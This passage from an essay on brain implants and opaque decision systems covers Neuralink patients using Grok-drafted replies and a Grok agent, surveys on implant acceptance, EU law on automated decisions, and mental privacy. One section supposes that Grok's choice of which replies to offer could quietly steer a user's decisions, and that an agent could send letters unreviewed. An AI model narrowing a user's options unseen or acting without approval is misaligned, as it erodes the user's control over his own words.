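Leggett kept some of what she had gained. Her seizures used to leave her confused for some time, which made it very hard to notice the feelings that came before them. She now recognises a "flip-floppy" feeling as a possible warning and takes her medicine, sometimes after asking her husband what he thinks. She no longer has seizures. She learned to recognise her own warning signs without learning how the algorithm worked, and she can act on them without a device, though she would still accept another one.

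Her story is striking, but such changes may not be typical. The system was remarkably effective for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial. *Narrative Devices* notes that, by Gilbert's own analysis, only two of the six people he interviewed described a change in their sense of self, though it suggests that his idea of such a change was too narrow. A two-year study of 12 patients with a different epilepsy implant, the first of its type approved in the United States, found no transformation of personality or sense of self, according to Taylor & Francis.

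That device stimulates the brain to treat seizures. NeuroVista's device predicted seizures and left patients to respond, which may be why it changed how some of them thought about themselves. But the samples are much too small to settle this. The patients in both studies also had a serious illness, and having fewer seizures could change their confidence whether or not an algorithm was involved.

### Choosing a reply that Grok has written

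An implant can also give its user access to an AI that writes for them. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He moves a cursor with his brain signals and uses a virtual keyboard. His experience suggests that this control can also be a burden, because the cursor may move when he isn't trying to use it. He and Neuralink's engineers created a "parking spot" for the cursor so that he could watch a film or take a nap. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, told The Debrief in *Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's First Brain Interface Recipient, Reflects on Neurotechnology* that the device was better than he had expected.

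Typing this way is still slow in conversation. In *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, Smith told Fox News about an app that listens to the people around him and offers replies written by the chatbot Grok. He selects one, and a copy of his old voice speaks it. He has also used Grok to draft posts on X. When people asked whether the words were his, he answered, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft" (quoted in Tangermann, *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*).

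His answer is reasonable. Politicians take responsibility for speeches that other people write, and officials sign letters that their staff draft. Smith can read each option, reject them all and type something else. He also gains a great deal from speed, because a witty reply loses most of its effect if it arrives two minutes after the joke.

Still, his contribution to a drafted reply can be small. If the app offers four replies of 20 words each, choosing one conveys 2 bits, while each reply contains about 100 bits by the estimate used for typing. Grok therefore supplies most of the wording, though bits don't measure authorship, since a single "no" can decide a great deal.

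Which replies Grok offers matters more than how it words them. If Smith's wife suggests a film and all four replies agree with her, he can still object, but only by typing slowly while everyone waits. Over many conversations, he might agree more often than he would otherwise. Neither he nor his listeners could easily notice, because they never learn which replies Grok left out. No published study has measured whether this happens to him.

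Harrell's language model also fills gaps, but he can compare its sentence with one he already had in mind. Smith may have had no particular sentence in mind when the options appeared. He judges whether a reply is acceptable, which is a weaker check. People often accept a sentence they would not have thought of. Sometimes it expresses their view better than they could have, but it can also take the place of a view they had not yet formed.

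### An agent that starts on an imagined command

In October 2026 Neuralink went further with another patient. Its VOICE trial is for people who have lost the ability to speak clearly. Participants have to make a deliberate mental effort, such as imagining that they are saying a phrase, because the implant does not pick up passing thoughts, as the Russian site ixbt.com explains in *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026). Engineers spent 72 hours at one participant's home and built eight experimental features.

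The fullest account is Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, about a man who had lost his speech. He could telephone his wife using a voice that the implant generated. The couple had begun their relationship on the telephone, and now they could joke that way again. He could also watch his brain signals in real time and find out which ways of imagining speech produced the strongest activity. This let him see what the machine responded to and adjust, but it did not show him how the decoder turned those signals into words.

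A third feature let the man start an AI agent by imagining that he was saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. A Grok agent then carried out the task on his computer by itself. The system had also begun to detect automatically when he was trying to speak. Before that, someone had to press a button to start and stop the decoding, which becomes difficult for people with ALS as they lose control of their muscles. Automatic detection makes him less dependent on other people, but it also means that software determines when he intends to give a command.

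With an agent, the man's control becomes less direct. Harrell intends each word and Smith approves a complete reply, but this man states a goal and Grok chooses the steps. The result now depends on two opaque systems. The decoder may get his words wrong, and the agent may misinterpret a sentence that the decoder got right. If he asked for a coffee and received tea, he would notice the error at once but would not know which system had made it. If he could not easily check the result of a task, he might never notice an error.

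Almost all of this information comes from Neuralink. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company tested the features with one person and has published no detailed figures for their speed, accuracy or reliability. It has released one early result for its speech system. A participant reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8%, according to ixbt.com's *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026) reports the company's warning that its volunteers' experiences may not reflect all cases. A moving telephone call does not show how often the system fails.

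None of these patients used an implant to make a public decision or to contest one. But if the man in the VOICE trial received the café owner's audit letter, he could tell the agent to answer it. The agent could search his accounts, find the $15,000 from the street festival and write to the tax office. He could then defend himself, where he might otherwise have needed a carer to read his records and type for him.

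If the agent sent the letter without showing it to him, the reply would be his in name only, and it might include an apology for a mistake he never made. Letting him read and approve the draft first would restore much of his part in the reply, though it would take longer. Even then, he would know no more about why the system had flagged him than a taxpayer who typed her own letter, because his implant is connected to his own computer, not to the tax office's, where the reasons for the score are held.

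## Surveys and legal texts: consent, access and control

Even if engineers went further than Neuralink and built an implant that let anyone follow the reasons behind the tax office's risk scores, people would still have to agree to the operation, someone would have to pay for it, and someone would control the device afterwards.

Danaher set three conditions for enhancement, which were that it arrives in time, reaches people beyond the wealthy and comes with public education. The NeuroVista patients lost their implants, which suggests a fourth condition, that the person with the device needs a secure say in who owns it, who updates it and who can switch it off.

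### Reaching everyone in time

In a hypothetical country with 100 million taxpayers, surgeons who fitted 1,000 implants a day would need about 274 years to reach everyone. At 100,000 a day, they would need less than three years. If each implant cost $10,000, the total bill would be $1 trillion. The tax office would probably change its system before every taxpayer had an implant, and everyone would then have to learn how the new version worked.

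The order in which people got implants would matter too. Suppose a tenth of café owners have them. When the system misreads their festival takings, they notice and complain, and the office corrects those errors. The remaining errors fall mostly on owners who can't see them. The office's overall accuracy might improve, yet an owner without an implant could be just as likely to be misjudged as before.

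Giving implants to 100 tax officers would be much cheaper than giving them to the taxpayers, but Danaher (2013) gives a reason to be wary of this. In *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, he suggests that enhancement could help judges learn to assess whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a court to hear. But he warns that enhancing judges without also enhancing jurors, litigants and lawyers may increase the threat of rule by experts. A tax office whose staff alone could follow its system would carry the same risk.

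Many people expect access to be unequal. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016) found that 73% of American adults thought brain chips would increase inequality because only the wealthy could get them at first. In the newest large American survey, by Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, 44.8% expected enhancement technologies to benefit mainly the wealthy, and 26.6% expected them to be accessible to everyone. Respondents mostly know little about the technology, so their guesses are poor evidence of what implants would cost, but they suggest that many people would doubt a government's promise of equal access.

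### Who controls the device

Someone could own an implant and still depend on its supplier for software, repairs and batteries. Suppose the tax office gave the café owner an implant so that he could check the office's scores. He would be relying on the office's device to find the office's mistakes. If an update made weak flags seem convincing to him, he would have no independent judgment to check them against. A government could also use such updates to influence how citizens judged it, and an election it won afterwards would be poor evidence that they consented to its rule.

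If he bought the implant from a company, he would no longer depend on the office, but he would depend on the company. Mint's *From Musk to Meta*, an opinion column, argues that the race to enhance the brain will almost certainly involve a race to mine it for data, and that implants from advertising businesses call for particular caution. It reports that venture capitalists invested $2.3 billion in neurotechnology in 2025, up from $293 million a decade earlier. Those investors will expect income, and a patient who has had surgery can't easily switch to a competitor.

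An off switch would help only partly, because an officer whose job requires an implant would have to stop working to use it. If she has relied on the implant for years, she may also have lost the ability to judge a return without it. Dividing the powers would be safer: the user could always switch the device off, an independent body would test updates before anyone installed them, and the supplier would set aside money to support its users if it closed.

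Americans seem to want users to have a good deal of control. In a late 2021 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 65% said that people who get brain chips should play a major role in setting the standards for their use. Fewer said this of the companies that make the chips (46%) or of federal agencies (44%).

### Would healthy people accept an implant?

The same survey is the best early baseline for attitudes to implants. According to Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains*, the centre questioned 10,260 American adults between 1 and 7 November 2021, drawing them from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The survey described chips that would let people "far more quickly and accurately process information". Only 20% said they would want one, and 78% would not. Asked about widespread use, 13% thought it a good idea for society,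 56% a bad idea, and 31% weren't sure.

Support depended heavily on the implant's purpose, with 77% favouring implants that would help paralysed people move but only 25% favouring implants for searching the internet by thought. The finding closest to Danaher's concern is that just 24% thought widespread use would improve people's decision-making, while 31% thought it would make it worse and 42% expected little change. People who doubt that an implant would help them decide have little reason to accept one as a means of taking part in government.

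These answers are easy to misreport. In the Pew survey, 59% said that widespread use would be *more acceptable* if people could turn the chip's effects on and off. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported this in Fortune as six in ten Americans being willing to consider an implant. But someone can find a chip with an off switch less objectionable and still refuse it. Many of the respondents must have done so, since only a fifth wanted one.

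*Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a February 2024 YouGov survey of 17 markets, in which 20% of respondents said they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain. The figure was 38% in India and 11% in both the United States and Great Britain. The Indian sample covered only urban residents, so it may not represent the whole country.

For *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 adults in Britain, mostly recruited through an online research panel. Participants could choose more than one kind of device for each purpose. For complete paralysis, 632 would consider a device that required surgery. To enhance abilities such as memory and attention, only 103 would, although 390 would consider a device that didn't require surgery. The sample was not representative, since two-thirds had a degree, but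 the contrast between purposes is large.

| Survey | People asked | What they were asked about | Would want or consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2016 | US adults | A surgically implanted chip for much better concentration and information processing | 32% |
| Pew Research Center, 2021 | US adults | A chip for processing information far faster and more accurately | 20% |
| Simeon, 2024 | US adults | A chip in the brain, with no stated benefit | 11% |
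| El-Osta and colleagues, 2023–24 | UK adults, not a representative sample | A device that requires surgery, to enhance thinking | 13% |
| Immordino and colleagues, 2025 | US adults | One of several enhancements or treatments, including gene editing and implants | 53% |

The survey questions differ too much for the table's figures of 32%, 11% and 53% to show a trend in American opinion. The YouGov question mentioned no benefit, while the most recent figure, 53%, combines responses about very different technologies and purposes. For example, some of Immordino and colleagues' participants read about gene editing to treat ageing skin, and others about an implant to improve memory. Their figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many people would accept a brain chip.

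### What hypothetical questions can show

In the experiment by Immordino and colleagues, the comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the overall result. They randomly assigned each of 5,556 people one scenario and asked whether they would adopt the technology if they could get it today. Every scenario mentioned a 1% chance of side effects, mild in some versions and severe in others. Some scenarios described restoring an ability to a normal level, and others raising it beyond that level.

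Describing the technology as an enhancement lowered adoption by about five percentage points, roughly as much as making the side effects severe. Participants were assigned a version at random, so the description probably caused the difference. For the tax office, this means that a safer implant might not win over people who object to enhancement as such.

The researchers also asked people who refused a health or productivity technology what would change their minds. In the productivity scenarios, respondents could name a salary increase of up to 100%. About 28% of everyone who read a health or productivity scenario said they would not adopt the technology whatever the benefit. Such refusal was about as common for implants as for gene editing. If people also refused in real life, a government that made participation depend on an implant would exclude a large minority, and paying people to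 accept one would not solve the problem.

Across all scenarios, about 44% of survey respondents chose strict regulation that kept the technology legal, and only about 6% chose a complete ban. Most of those who would adopt it still wanted strict rules, and most who would never adopt it didn't want to stop others. Respondents seem to treat an implant as each adult's own choice, which is hard to reconcile with making it a condition of a public right.

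Nobody can infer from these answers how many people would have the operation. In the British survey, 65% had never heard of brain-computer interfaces. People might also change their answers after meeting a surgeon or seeing colleagues receive implants safely. Casey Harrell's decision shows how much illness affects the choice. None of these surveys included a question about accepting an implant to understand a government decision. Someone might refuse an implant that made her more productive but want one that let her defend herself against a false accusation, or the reverse.

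### What European law requires of a decision

European Union laws address opaque decisions without relying on human-machine integration. They require organisations to explain their systems to people and designers to build systems that people can supervise.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a computer if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Danaher quoted an earlier version of this rule from a 1995 directive. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

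It is uncertain whether this would protect the café owner if he traded in an EU country. If an officer signs the audit letter, the tax office can argue that the computer did not decide by itself. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited such arguments in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score. A tax officer who spends five minutes on each return and nearly always follows the system might be relying on it that heavily. But the GDPR's preamble lists detecting tax evasion as a purpose for which national law may authorise automated decisions, and the regulation lets states restrict people's data rights for tax purposes.

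The Court went further on explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit too weak. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the parties disputed what this means. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must see the information and weigh the interests involved.

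The Court suggested that an explanation could show how much the result would have changed with different personal data. For the café owner, it might read: "If your card receipts had matched your declared sales, your score would have been 34 instead of 91." He could answer that the extra $15,000 belonged to the neighbouring stall. Such an explanation would largely pass the test of comprehension, since it reveals a factor the owner can challenge. It works less well when many factors interact, because changing them one at a time may miss the combination that mattered.

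### What the AI Act requires of designers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many systems used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

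Under the 2024 text, most of these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed areas such as credit and benefits.

The tax case may fall outside Article 14. Under the Act's preamble, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The officer reviewing the café's return may therefore have fewer guarantees than a bank employee reviewing a loan application, although both may receive the same unexplained score.

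These laws require an overseer to learn how a system behaves, but not to change her brain. A company can't meet its duties under Article 14 by arguing that an enhanced person would understand its product. Danaher prefers to combine legal review with enhancement, and these laws are close to the first half of that combination. He worries that review would hand power to experts. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly addresses this by requiring an explanation that suits the person affected, though someone still has to check that the explanation is true.

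### When the law just adds a human

Legislators often require human involvement without working out what the human is supposed to achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator who notices that an algorithm lacks judgement may add a person to supply it and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues argue that a human-machine system has problems of its own, so a law has to regulate the whole system. The experiments on people who checked AI answers support this, since people often failed to correct the AI even when they had the power to.

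The three disagree about how good algorithms are, with Price more optimistic than Crootof, but they agree that lawmakers must first decide what role the human is there to play. A tax officer might be there to correct errors, give the taxpayer reasons, treat him with dignity, slow the process down, or take the blame. An officer needs time and information to correct errors, but not to take the blame. If the law requires only "human review", the office can comply by having an officer do nothing but sign.

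Crootof and colleagues consider staff and organisations as well as technology, and recommend learning from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They treat a 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example to avoid. The final Act requires overseers to have training and authority but sets no minimum time per case. An office could therefore formally satisfy much of Article 14 and still give each officer 100 returns a day.

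Their argument also applies to implants. An office that responded to poor oversight by enhancing its officers would again be adding human capacity without asking what the officers were meant to do. An officer who could follow all 4,000 factors would still achieve little if her manager penalised her for cancelling audits.

### Brain data and mental privacy

An implant that helped an officer understand a return might also reveal that she was tired, frightened of her manager or sympathetic to the café owner. Her employer might find this useful, and she might never have chosen to share it. *Mental privacy* means protection against others collecting or using such information about a person's mind.

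In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard of its kind. It covers devices from design to disposal but is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that the Recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy, prevent misuse in business and employment, and ensure fair access to therapeutic devices. It also draws attention to products that can influence behaviour or make people dependent on them.

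The Recommendation emphasizes therapeutic devices, so it supports fair access for someone like Harrell, who needs an implant to speak. Danaher's condition on access goes much further, because it would require giving every healthy taxpayer an implant for understanding the tax office.

Some countries and states have binding rules. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data it had collected from a former senator who used its headset. In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. California's law applies to businesses, so it would restrict the company that sold the officer her implant but not a government office that employed her.

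Privacy can conflict with accountability. If the café owner suspected that a device had made the officer's judgement for her, an investigator would want to know what had happened in the officer's brain. A workable rule might require a permanent record of everything the device *wrote* to her brain but ban keeping what it *read*, unless she needed it for her own treatment. The investigator could then check for manipulation without seeing her private reactions. The record would have to be intelligible, or the office would have added a second opaque system.

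### Would a right to take part become pressure to have surgery?

Even a safe, private and free implant raises a problem if people need it in order to use their rights. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. People have a right to understand and take part in decisions that coerce them.
2. A public body adopts a system that nobody can follow without an implant.
3. Anyone who refuses the implant can therefore no longer use that right.
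4. Losing it is a serious harm, which many people would go to great lengths to avoid.
5. So the public body has put pressure on people to have brain surgery.

Many people expect such pressure even without a legal right at stake. In the 2021 survey by Pew Research Center, 60% of respondents thought that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread. According to the same report, some American states have already banned employers from requiring staff to have microchips or other implanted devices. Such laws could protect the tax officer's job, but they would not help the café owner understand his score.

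Danaher answered a similar objection in 2013. Klaming and Vedder had suggested using magnetic stimulation of the brain to improve eyewitnesses' memories for trials. Critics feared that witnesses who declined might be prosecuted for obstructing justice, or at least feel strong social pressure to agree. Danaher made three replies, and each has a counterpart in the tax case.

Danaher proposed a legal exemption so that nobody could be punished for refusing enhancement. He also argued that societies accept some similar coercion, such as compulsory schooling and jury duty. The comparison with school is weaker for an implant than for a drug or a brief treatment, because a company could update the implant or, if it ran out of money, remove it. A school has no such control over a former pupil's brain, and she can criticise what her teachers taught her. Danaher accepted that enhancement may carry greater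 risks than jury duty and said that people would have to assess those risks for each technology.

Danaher's most ambitious reply is that enhancement would be an offer rather than a threat. He uses a definition from the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer, on which one person coerces another by credibly threatening to make her worse off than she already is unless she does something she would not otherwise do. A robber who demands "your money or your life" is coercive in this sense, but a drug company that charges a dying patient for a cure is not, because she was already dying and the company gives her a chance to live. Danaher argues that experts already understand more than other citizens, so enhancement likewise offers people a way out of a bad situation.

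This works only if the person making the offer did not create the bad situation. The drug company's offer would look very different if the company had poisoned the patient. Suppose that last year the café owner could ask an inspector why she had chosen his return and get an answer. This year the office replaces her with an opaque system and offers him an implant so that he can follow it. The offer makes him better off than he would be with the opaque system and no implant, but the office has taken away the explanation he could understand without one.

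The reply is stronger where nobody could ever have explained the decision. If the office has always used evidence too complicated for ordinary taxpayers to assess, an implant would give them something new. Danaher's own example, scientific evidence in court, is a case like this. But Danaher's 2016 paper is about public bodies increasing their reliance on opaque systems, and in those cases the arrangement before the increase is the fairer baseline.

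That leaves the legal exemption, which would have to spare the café owner a fine and also give him another way to examine and challenge the decision, such as the kind of explanation the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the office can provide that explanation, he loses little by refusing the implant, but he also never needed the implant to understand his score. Otherwise, the exemption protects him from punishment but leaves his score of 91 unexplained.
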